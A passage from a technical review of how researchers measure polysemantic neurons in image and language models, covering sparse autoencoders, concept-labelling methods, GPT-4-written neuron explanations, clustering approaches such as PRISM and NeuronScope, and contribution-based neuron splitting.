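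The rater was one of the paper's authors and may have been able to guess which items were neurons, but the difference is too large for a small bias to explain. Automatic tests by Anthropic's model Claude also favoured the learned directions. Using its own explanations, Claude could tell which words a direction promoted 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. These results measure interpretability rather than polysemanticity. A neuron with many unrelated triggers would probably score 0, but so could a neuron that responds to one thing the rater did not recognise. The model also had only one layer and 512 neurons for the whole Pile, so it may mix meanings more than a larger model does.

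Learned directions do not settle how finely to divide meanings either, because the number of separate meanings found for base64 depends partly on how many directions the researchers allow. With 512 directions, the autoencoder had one for base64. With 4,096, it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers had not expected the third and understood it only after decoding some of its examples.

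In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda, who was not on the Anthropic team, reported results from an autoencoder for another one-layer model. About 4% of the learned directions could each be accounted for by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% were each spread over more than ten. This makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to Anthropic's model, but it provides little evidence about models with many layers.

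### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later research applied similar methods to larger models, and much of it agrees that learned directions are easier to interpret than neurons. *NeuronScope*, described in the first section, also found a neuron with several distinct groups of triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has many more layers and neurons than Anthropic's small model. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that researchers who used language models to write and test explanations also found sparse autoencoder features more monosemantic than MLP neurons.

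Other recent work suggests that the gap is smaller than the ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* implied. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, where "memories" refers to the neurons that Geva and colleagues studied. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. It concludes that many of the features they learn are "neurons in disguise", but it also cites standard tests on which learned features score higher than individual neurons.

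Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied word vectors) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons represent the intermediate step of finding the state, and changing those neurons changes the answer. Such small groups would be unexpected if the model spread every feature thinly over thousands of neurons.

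These results are compatible with polysemantic neurons, because the experiments identify which neurons matter for one task but do not test what else those neurons do. A neuron could help map Dallas to Texas and also fire on recipes, and a test without recipes would not reveal this. The three "social security" neurons in Pythia form a small and effective group even though each is polysemantic.

The evidence therefore suggests that mixed neurons still occur in models of about eight billion parameters, but many neurons are more useful for explaining a model than the one-layer results suggested. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger, and outside researchers cannot inspect the neurons of models with private weights. It is unclear whether neurons in the leading models are more or less mixed. A larger model has more neurons to dedicate to particular features, but it probably also represents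 more features.

### What the strongest examples leave out

As with images, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only a tiny part of what it responds to. Someone who read only the top 20 examples for neuron 111 in Pythia would miss nearly all the unrelated phrases that activate it.

The list of strongest examples also depends on the corpus. Gurnee and colleagues found one set of examples for that neuron in 300 million tokens and a different set in 10 billion, where 16 of the top 20 were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". A larger corpus is better for finding rare triggers, but one unusual trigger may fill most of the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking several datasets. For a neuron that seems to detect French, Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at its strongest examples in documents where you would not expect much French.

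Weak activations are a separate problem because adding more text of the same kind does not bring them to the top of the list. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples and the other triggers appear only at lower activations. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. Even their Arabic direction was less specific at lower activations, with Arabic accounting for 98% of its activations above 5 but only 25% of the weakest ones.

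Weak activations could still have a large total effect because there are so many of them, as with the lower-ranked images in ResNet-50. They matter in a language model only if later parts of the model respond to them rather than treat them as noise, and reading the examples can't show whether this happens.

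## Measuring how many neurons are polysemantic

To count polysemantic neurons, researchers need a test they can apply to thousands of neurons without reading every example. One approach gives each neuron a single description and measures how well that description predicts when the neuron fires, assuming that no single description will fit a neuron with several meanings. Another sorts the inputs that activate a neuron into groups and counts the groups. Both approaches produce numbers for whole layers, but neither measures polysemanticity directly.

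### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the first approach with image networks. They combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method then treats each neuron as if its job were to find one concept:

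1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Mark the region M of each image where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare M with the region C that shows a given concept. The score, called intersection over union or IoU, is the area that M and C share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas added up over the images.
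5. Label the neuron with its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

A polysemantic neuron can easily pass this test. Suppose cats and cars each cover 1% of all pixels and never overlap, and a neuron's marked region covers 0.5%. If the region lies entirely on cats, the neuron scores 0.5/1 = 0.5 for "cat". If half the region lies on cats and half on cars, it scores 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for each concept, which is five times the threshold. Bau and colleagues note that one neuron can detect several concepts, but they keep only the top label, so their count of detectors can include polysemantic neurons as well as monosemantic ones.

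A neuron with one meaning can also fail the test. If a concept covered 20% of all pixels, a neuron that fired on nothing else could score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025. A neuron will also score badly if Broden has no label for what it detects. Bau and colleagues checked their labels by showing people the image regions that most activated each neuron of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colour and texture labels often did not match what the neurons detected. Raters accepted 91% of labels written by other people in the fifth layer and 82% in the first.

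The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same layer, as in the rotation test on AlexNet described earlier. The rotation reduced the number of different concepts that had a detector by 80%. Both versions were scored with the same labels and threshold, so a difference in labels or threshold can't explain the drop.

### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let a description combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, "cat OR car" covers 2% of the pixels and contains the whole marked region of the mixed neuron, so it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25, compared with 0.2 for "cat" alone. The program extends each of the ten best formulas found so far with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

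They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some single labels were too narrow. Unit 106 had the label "bullring", but a longer formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields raised its score from 0.05 to 0.17.

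A formula full of ORs does not by itself show that a neuron is polysemantic, so Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 40 of them, or 31%, fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as several kinds of tower.
- 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated although the images shared a visual property. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the neuron detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
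- 10 detected a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The measured share depends heavily on how the neurons are judged. A program that compared only the words in the formulas would probably have counted the 28 neurons in the second group as polysemantic too, raising the share from 31% to 53%. Someone who looked harder might find a shared visual property in some of the remaining 40.

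*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may also miss the best formula because it keeps only ten candidates at each step, and that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 280 trillion operations. Missing labels are easier to deal with. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of human annotators to mark the concepts in the images, so a researcher who suspects that a neuron detects vertical rails can add "vertical rails" to the list and search again.

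A high score can also be misleading. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons, unit 473, scored 0.586, far above typical image neurons. Its formula is, roughly, that the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of sentences meet that condition, so any neuron that fires on most pairs will match it well. Mu and Andreas labelled the neuron's meaning "unclear".

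### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Labels of this kind are harder to prepare for text, where a neuron might respond to anything from a suffix to a literary genre. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write explanations instead. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the activation at each token, and it generated a short explanation. They then gave it only the explanation and some text, and it predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Each explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

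They did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in the model. According to later accounts of the work, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so these neurons had scores above about 0.71.

The other 98% are not necessarily polysemantic. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples. The neurons were the same in each case, so part of the shortfall must come from the explanations. The predictions may also be wrong even when the explanation is right. And some neurons may have no meaning that anyone could put into words, rather than several meanings.

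Even with perfect descriptions and predictions, the score would not distinguish neurons with one meaning from those with two. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 1 on Korean text and on recipes, each of which makes up 1% of the tokens, and 0 on everything else. An explanation that mentions only Korean predicts 1 for the Korean tokens and 0 for the rest. Its correlation with the true activations is 0.70, so it captures almost half of the variance. If the neuron had four equally common triggers, an explanation that named one would capture about a quarter. But the explanation "Korean text or recipes" would score 1 for the original neuron, because the score does not penalise listing unrelated things.

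*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. It checked whether each neuron fired on all text that referred to the concept in its explanation, and only on that text, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. Even for the most confident explanations, error rates were high and the neurons had little or no causal effect. A good score therefore doesn't establish what a neuron does, let alone that it does only one thing.

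### Five descriptions for each neuron

The second approach allows several descriptions from the start. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, process each neuron as follows:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and sample 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation.
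2. Convert each excerpt to a vector with a separate language model, so that excerpts with similar content have similar vectors.
3. Divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means, a standard method that places each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.
5. Convert the five descriptions to vectors and average the cosine similarity of all ten pairs.

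The last number is called the polysemanticity score, although a lower score means the neuron is more polysemantic. PRISM always produces five clusters, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. If a neuron responds only to units of time, PRISM should produce five descriptions of units of time, with a high average similarity.

Kopf and colleagues test the descriptions separately. A language model writes ten texts for each description, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the description activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives averages over 60 neurons from each model, 20 from each of three layers.

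| Model | Best earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The middle column is more informative about polysemanticity than the last, which Kopf and colleagues emphasise. The best of five imperfect descriptions will tend to beat a single one even if the five are no better on average. If a neuron had five meanings and PRISM described all of them correctly, texts written for any of the five should activate it, and the average would also be high. An average of 0.52 suggests that most of the descriptions for Llama do not name real triggers. The test may underrate some of them, because it averages activation over a whole text and could miss a neuron that fires on only one or two words.

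This affects how to read the polysemanticity scores. For Llama, the similarity between a neuron's five descriptions was low, often close to that of descriptions picked at random from different neurons. Its neurons may be extremely polysemantic, but poor descriptions would also have little in common. For GPT-2 XL, where the descriptions are better, low similarity is stronger evidence of polysemanticity. PRISM also found varied triggers for a neuron that earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic".

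Seven people read the clusters for a total of eight neurons and learned directions and rated how coherent each set was. Their ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores. For example, they rated one GPT-2 XL neuron 0.40, and its PRISM score was 0.38. This agreement supports using cosine similarity as a substitute for human judgment of relatedness, though the researchers chose the eight cases as representative examples, and the raters saw clusters that PRISM had already made.

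### Counting clusters of explanations

*NeuronScope* counts a neuron's meanings by clustering descriptions of what activates it. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, writes broad explanations that include every plausible trigger, and splits them into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'." Another model converts these sentences to vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups vectors that lie close together. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, and two similar sentences are enough to form one. GPT-4o then rewrites one sentence from each cluster up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations.

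The table gives the average number of clusters per neuron and the average correlation between predicted and actual activations. Each range covers four layers of an openly available model.

| Model | Clusters per neuron | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 4.48–5.53 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | 2.22–2.49 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 2.26–2.42 | 0.56–0.59 |

The researchers took the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so these averages do not describe typical neurons. A neuron that fires often has more chances to fire on different things. Llama has about twice as many clusters per neuron as the other two models, but GPT-4o's explanations of its neurons were also the least accurate, which may account for part of the difference.

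The clusters also need not be unrelated. For neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the program found three:

- common words with altered spelling, such as inserted characters, added accents or odd capitals
- irregular strings of characters with no recognisable word behind them
- unfamiliar runs of vowels or consonants inside words, especially at the beginning or end

All three could be cases of unusual spelling, which would make this neuron multifaceted but not polysemantic by the definition in *Zoom In*. Neuron 12085 in the same layer is a clearer case. Its three final explanations are the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The first two are special cases of the third. By contrast, the explanations for neuron 8893 include comment symbols in Python, the plus signs that mark added lines in records of code changes,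 and faulty code. These are harder to unite, though all concern programming.

*NeuronScope* groups GPT-4o's descriptions of what activates a neuron rather than the passages that activated it. If GPT-4o describes the same trigger in two sufficiently different ways, the trigger is counted twice, and if GPT-4o overlooks a trigger, the count is too low. PRISM avoids this problem by clustering the passages, but it may separate two passages on different subjects even when the same word activated the neuron in both.

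### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, apply clustering to the image network ResNet-50. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron, convert them to vectors with CLIP, and use k-means to divide them into two, three, four or five clusters. They choose the number of clusters by the silhouette, which for a single patch is

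s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the patch's average distance to the other patches in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the patch clearly belongs where it is. The index combines three measurements:

- S is the average silhouette, which shows how well separated the clusters are.
- Q is the normalized mutual information between the clusters and the categories of the images. It is 0 if knowing the cluster tells you nothing about the category and 1 if the two match exactly.
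- D measures how easily CLIP can name the clusters. For each cluster, CLIP compares the average vector with 1,602 short phrases, and D is the average gap between the best match and the second best.

Gupta and Kumar compare each measurement with 20 values from data without the relevant structure. They rotate the vectors at random for S, shuffle the patches between clusters for Q, and use unrelated or shuffled phrases for D. If the measurement is z standard deviations above the average of these values, its calibrated score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 for large z. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores. A neuron at chance on all three measurements has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. A neuron two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.88³ = 0.68, but this falls to 0.39 if one of the three is at chance.

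A real neuron scored higher than a randomised one about 99% of the time in the last group of layers and 94% of the time in the group before it. Scores were also clearly higher in the last group, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as an increase in polysemanticity with depth. But Q and D are higher for clusters that match image categories or have obvious names, and later layers detect more things of that kind, such as dog faces and wheels, while earlier layers detect textures. So the index could rise with depth even if the share of polysemantic neurons stayed the same. PRISM found no consistent trend across the layers of language models.

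The calibration of S has a more basic problem. A rotation leaves all distances between vectors unchanged, as Gupta and Kumar note, and the silhouette depends only on distances. The rotated data should therefore score the same as the original, apart from small random differences in the clustering, and the calibrated S should be near 0.5 for every neuron. Yet S alone reportedly separated real from randomised neurons perfectly in the last group of layers. Either the program differed from the paper's description, or the separation has another cause.

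The search also starts at two clusters, so the method cannot conclude that a neuron's patches form a single group and instead relies on low values of S, Q and D to mark such neurons. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces, did receive a lower score because CLIP could not give its clusters distinct names. The rankings are also unstable. Using the top 40 patches instead of the top 50 gave a ranking that had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original, and replacing CLIP's text model gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D.

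Gupta and Kumar then tested the clusters of ten neurons with high scores. In each image, they replaced the patch that most activated the neuron with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Placing the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect on the activation at the original position. These results show that what the patches in a cluster have in common activates the neuron.

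However, pasting in a patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered the activation. If the neuron responds strongly to two separate things, swapping one for the other should leave it strongly active. A small decrease would still be consistent with this, since one trigger may be weaker or the pasted patch may fit badly into its new surroundings. But the experiment is better evidence for one trigger per image than for two triggers per neuron.

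### How the threshold changes the count

Any method that counts clusters needs a rule for how different two examples must be to belong to separate clusters. Suppose the ten top examples of an invented neuron are three cake recipes, two soup recipes, three football reports and two tennis reports. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, two texts of the same kind are 0.1 apart. Cake and soup recipes are 0.4 apart, as are football and tennis reports. Any recipe is 0.8 from any sports report. A program puts two texts in the same cluster if the distance between them is below a threshold.

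| Threshold | Groups | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | cakes; soups; football; tennis | 4 |
| 0.5 | recipes; sport | 2 |
| 0.9 | all ten texts | 1 |

Most people would probably choose two, because recipes and sport seem unrelated while cakes and soups do not. That choice relies on a judgment about cooking and sport, since the distances give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.2.

Letting a program choose the number of groups only makes the decision harder to see. With these distances, the average silhouette is 0.75 for four groups and 0.65 for two, so the rule that Gupta and Kumar use would choose four. If texts of the same kind were 0.2 apart instead of 0.1, the values would be 0.50 and 0.60, and the rule would choose two. Using a different model to convert the texts to vectors could cause this change, even if the neuron and its examples stayed the same.

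PRISM uses a fixed number of clusters and averages the similarity between their descriptions, which loses different information. Five clusters would split one of the four kinds, perhaps the cakes, into two. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the ten pairs of descriptions would have an average similarity of 0.39. A neuron with five loosely related triggers, each pair 0.39 similar, would get the same score as this neuron, whose triggers form two tight groups unrelated to each other.

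### Which figures can be compared

The most comparable shares come from studies in which people judged whether a neuron's triggers were unrelated. Mu and Andreas found that 31% of 128 neurons were polysemantic, which implies a range of roughly 23% to 39% for the whole layer. Goh and colleagues found nine out of 50 in CLIP, which implies 7% to 29%. Both studies looked at the last convolutional layer of an image network and separated neurons with related triggers from polysemantic ones. The ranges overlap, so the results are compatible, although the effects of using different judges and different networks could have cancelled each other out.

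Subtracting the share of neurons with good explanations from 100% does not give the share of polysemantic neurons. The share with good explanations also can't be compared with Mu and Andreas's figure, because it measures the success of GPT-4's descriptions, while theirs measures human judgments of relatedness. The 60% that Haider and colleagues reported for GPT-2 is a third measure, which counts neurons that appear on overlapping lists.

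Average numbers of meanings are also hard to compare because studies count different things. Geva and colleagues report 3.6 patterns per neuron, as identified by human readers, while *NeuronScope*'s 2.2 to 5.5 are groups of sentences written by GPT-4o. A higher average in one study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its model's neurons are more mixed.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the threshold, the labels and the judge stay the same. Even then, the descriptions have to be equally good for both groups of neurons, which was not the case for Llama and Gemma in *NeuronScope*. To help with this, clustering studies could use a control like Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sentences, running random passages through the whole procedure, including the step that writes the descriptions. They could also report the count at several thresholds. If Llama's neurons had more meanings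 than Gemma's at every reasonable threshold, the exact numbers would matter much less.

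## Experiments that test whether a neuron's meanings are separate

The inputs that activate a neuron are often not enough to tell whether it has two meanings or one that the observer has missed. One test is to trace which neurons in the layer below activate it for each kind of input. If it responds to cats and cars for separate reasons, these should be different neurons. Another test is to compare inputs that share one property but differ in another, such as the same word used with different meanings, and see which property the neuron responds to.

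### What makes a neuron fire

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which measure fur, chrome and pairs of round shapes. A picture of a cat gives them the values 2, 0 and 1, and a picture of a car gives them 0, 2 and 1. Each input contributes its value multiplied by its weight, and with no bias the activation is the sum of these contributions. The table compares two invented neurons with different weights.

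| Weights | Contributions for the cat | Contributions for the car | Activation for each picture | Cosine similarity of the contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 2.8 | 0.2, 0, 2.8 | 0, 0.2, 2.8 | 3 | 0.99 |

Both neurons have an activation of 3 for both pictures, so nobody could tell them apart from their activations alone. The contributions to each activation show that the first neuron fires mostly because of fur in one picture and chrome in the other, while the second detects round shapes.

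Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to ResNet-50 and two related image networks. They studied the neurons in the penultimate layer, as follows:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. If neuron i in that layer has activation Aᵢ and the neuron under study has activation Aₖ, the contribution is Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ. For a plain weighted sum the derivative is the weight, so this gives the contributions in the table.
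3. Use k-means to divide the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters.
4. Treat the centre of each cluster as a "virtual neuron". To find out which one is responsible for a new image, calculate the contributions for that image and see which centre is closer.

The Polysemanticity Index groups image patches by their CLIP embeddings, whereas this method groups images by what caused the neuron to fire. For unit 1929 of ResNet-50, it produced two clusters, one of lipstick images and one of wild boar images.

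Unit 1506 is harder to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues describe one of its clusters as white spots on dark circular objects and the other as white spots on birds' wings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) lists its triggers as clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks. The unit looks clearly polysemantic on the second description, but on the first it has one visual meaning that occurs in two settings. The clusters show that different lower neurons activate it in the two settings, but not whether white spots are one meaning or two.

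To test whether the split helped, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part the neuron responded to and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Clustering by contributions to the neuron produced clusters whose crops were more alike, and more distinct from those in other clusters, than clustering by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, the method used in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. The whole layer's activations also reflect parts of the image that the neuron doesn't use, which contributions leave out. For example, unit 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contain aeroplanes and boats. These affect other neurons in the layer, so two images with similar horizons can have different layer activations.

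The method can also reveal a single meaning that people would miss. Unit 271 responds to toy windmills and dogs, which CLIP puts in separate clusters. But the contributions were similar, and the unit seems to detect triangular shapes, such as windmill blades and dogs' ears. People have looked for a shared property like this in InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron without finding one. Unit 271 also shows that CLIP is an imperfect way to evaluate the method, since a comparison with CLIP's clusters would have counted the correct answer as a failure.

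As with PRISM, the number of clusters is fixed in advance, so the evidence for two meanings is the distance between the clusters. When Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to cluster each neuron's images, the clusters were much more clearly separated for a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons than for the rest. They took these neurons to be more polysemantic.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

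The virtual neurons in *PURE* are labels for images, so the network and its accuracy don't change. But you can't make a feature visualization of a virtual neuron or switch it off. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split the neuron itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their main example is channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They averaged the contributions over all training images of each class. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.47, just below the 0.5 they had chosen as the limit for calling a channel polysemantic.

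They then replaced the channel with three new ones. The first keeps all the original incoming weights except those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second keeps all except those that matter mainly for clocks. Weights in neither group appear in both channels and would count twice, so the third channel contains only these weights, and the network subtracts it to recover the original activation.

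On new images of clocks, the clock channel behaved much like the original and the cauliflower channel hardly responded. The reverse was true for cauliflowers. Across all the channels that met the definition, the new channel matching the image's class averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class, and the other new channel averaged −9% or −21%. Feature visualizations were also clearer, although the one for clocks still showed faint cauliflower patterns. The method needs labelled classes, so it would miss two meanings within one class.

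*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. The method calculates contributions for the image positions where a unit is most active, then clusters these contributions with HDBSCAN. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, the unit stays unchanged. Otherwise, the method creates a subunit for each cluster and divides the unit's original weights among the subunits. Each weight goes to the subunit whose cluster relies on it most, or to a group of subunits if their clusters rely on it about equally. If no cluster or group clearly relies on the weight more than the rest, all the subunits get an equal share.

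For the first neuron in the table above, the cat subunit would get the fur weight, the car subunit would get the chrome weight, and each would get half of the weight for round shapes. The cat subunit would then have an activation of 2.5 for the cat and 0.5 for the car, and the car subunit would have 0.5 for the cat and 2.5 for the car. The two activations add up to 3 for each picture, as before, so the later layers receive the same number and the network's answers don't change.

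Bağcı and colleagues tested this mainly on DINOv2, a transformer image model from Meta. The table gives two of their measures. Coherence is the similarity of the images that activate a unit most, measured with DINOv2 itself on a scale from 0 to 100. Prediction is the average correlation between a unit's activation on new images and the activation expected if it responded to a single named concept.

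| Units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 0.10 |
| Original, split at random | 35.7 | 0.13 |
| Split by contributions (*DUNE*) | 64.9 | 0.34 |
| Best sparse autoencoder for coherence | 56.9 | 0.32 |

The random split serves as a control, because splitting one unit into eight might produce narrower units just by increasing their number. Dividing the weights at random made almost no difference, so the improvement comes from the pattern of contributions. Image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while replacing the original activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction reduced it by up to seven percentage points. Even after the split, a correlation of 0.34 means that one concept explains only about a tenth of the variation in a typical subunit.

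These results are weaker evidence about neurons than they seem, because the units that Bağcı and colleagues split in DINOv2 are the 768 components of an MLP's output vector, not the 3,072 neurons inside the MLP, which supply the contributions. As with BERT's sentence vector, such components are less likely to have a single meaning, and in one experiment the method split 673 of them. Their tests on language models have the same limitation. One unit of Google's Gemma 3 270M responded to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and the method divided it into 24 subunits. That doesn't mean the unit has 24 meanings, because the number of subunits depends on the minimum cluster size set for HDBSCAN, which the researchers adjusted to match the size of the autoencoders they were comparing.

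Two triggers with separate causes can still be related. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so a test based on contributions would probably separate the two, although both are dog heads. The test can rule out a single shared detail, such as round shapes, but not a single idea with several appearances. A shared cause also doesn't prove that there is only one meaning. If a neuron in the layer below responded to both cats and cars, its response to either would reach the next layer through the same weight, and their contributions would look alike.

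### The same word or the same meaning

Text makes it easier to separate two possible explanations, because a word's spelling and its meaning can vary independently. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa compared four kinds of sentence pairs. The table shows each kind for the word "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" in two sentences about money | "bank" in sentences about money and about a river |
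| **Different word** | "bank" and a synonym such as "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word such as "kick" |

The researchers took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled each word with its WordNet sense. Each word had two clearly different senses and at least five sentences for each sense. Only 251 of the words had a suitable synonym. The researchers ran the sentences through nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion). In each layer, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the chosen word, then calculated the cosine similarity, or overlap, for each pair of sentences.

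In all nine models, the overlap was highest when both the word and the meaning were the same, and lowest when both were different. The same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning, so neurons that fire for both kinds of bank may do so because of the word itself.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference in a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (W − S) / (B − N)

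W is the average overlap when only the word matches, S when only the meaning matches, B when both match, and N when neither does. A positive ratio means the word matters more than the meaning, and a ratio of 1 means the word accounts for the whole difference between B and N.

For LLaMA-2-70B, W was 0.117, S was 0.076 and R was 0.45, averaged over the layers. The numerator of R is 0.117 − 0.076 = 0.041, so the denominator must be about 0.041/0.45 = 0.091. The denominator is the full range from sentences that share neither word nor meaning to sentences that share both.

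If the effects of word and meaning simply add up, the word accounts for nearly three quarters of this range, not the 45% that the ratio of 0.45 might suggest. The two effects have a sum of 0.091 and a difference of 0.041, so the word contributes 0.066 and the meaning 0.025. On the same assumption, the overlap would be only about 0.14 even for the same word with the same meaning, so most of what the neurons do depends on something else, presumably the rest of the sentence. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in every model they checked. This supports the assumption for models with a wide range, but with a range of 0.09, an interaction of that size could change the shares considerably.

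The word matters most in the early layers. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in LLaMA-2-13B it falls from 0.91 to a minimum of 0.25. You would expect this if the model starts with the word and gradually computes its meaning. The word vectors that enter the first layer already have ratios between 0.71 and 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLPs do more than inherit this effect, because in GPT-2 and similar models the ratio is higher in the first layer than in those vectors. But in GPT-2 it rises only from 0.71 to 0.74, and in the later layers they report, the ratio is lower than in the original vectors. The overlap could therefore be largely inherited.

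The texts in SemCor date from the 1960s, so the researchers repeated the experiment on three of the models, using 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. In every layer, the same word again produced more overlap than the same meaning.

### Neurons that ignore a word's sense

To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activation for a word's two senses and divided the difference by the typical spread within each sense. They called a neuron "sense-blind" if this ratio was below 0.5 and "sense-selective" if it was above 2. Suppose a neuron's activations for each sense of "bank" have a spread of 0.5. If its averages for money and rivers are 1.1 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.2 and the neuron is sense-blind. If the averages are 3 and 1, the ratio is 4 and the neuron is sense-selective. Fewer than 2% of the neurons in any layer they report were sense-selective.

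These measurements are noisy because there were only about ten sentences per sense. With so few, a neuron whose activation didn't depend on the word's sense would still score above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time. So although 67.3% of GPT-2's word detectors were found to be sense-blind, the true share could be close to 100%.

If the two groups have different functions, removing them should have different effects. The researchers replaced the activations of chosen neurons in GPT-2 with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. Each group had 142 neurons, and the results are averages over 53 words.

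| Neurons removed | Sentences with the first sense | Sentences with the second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

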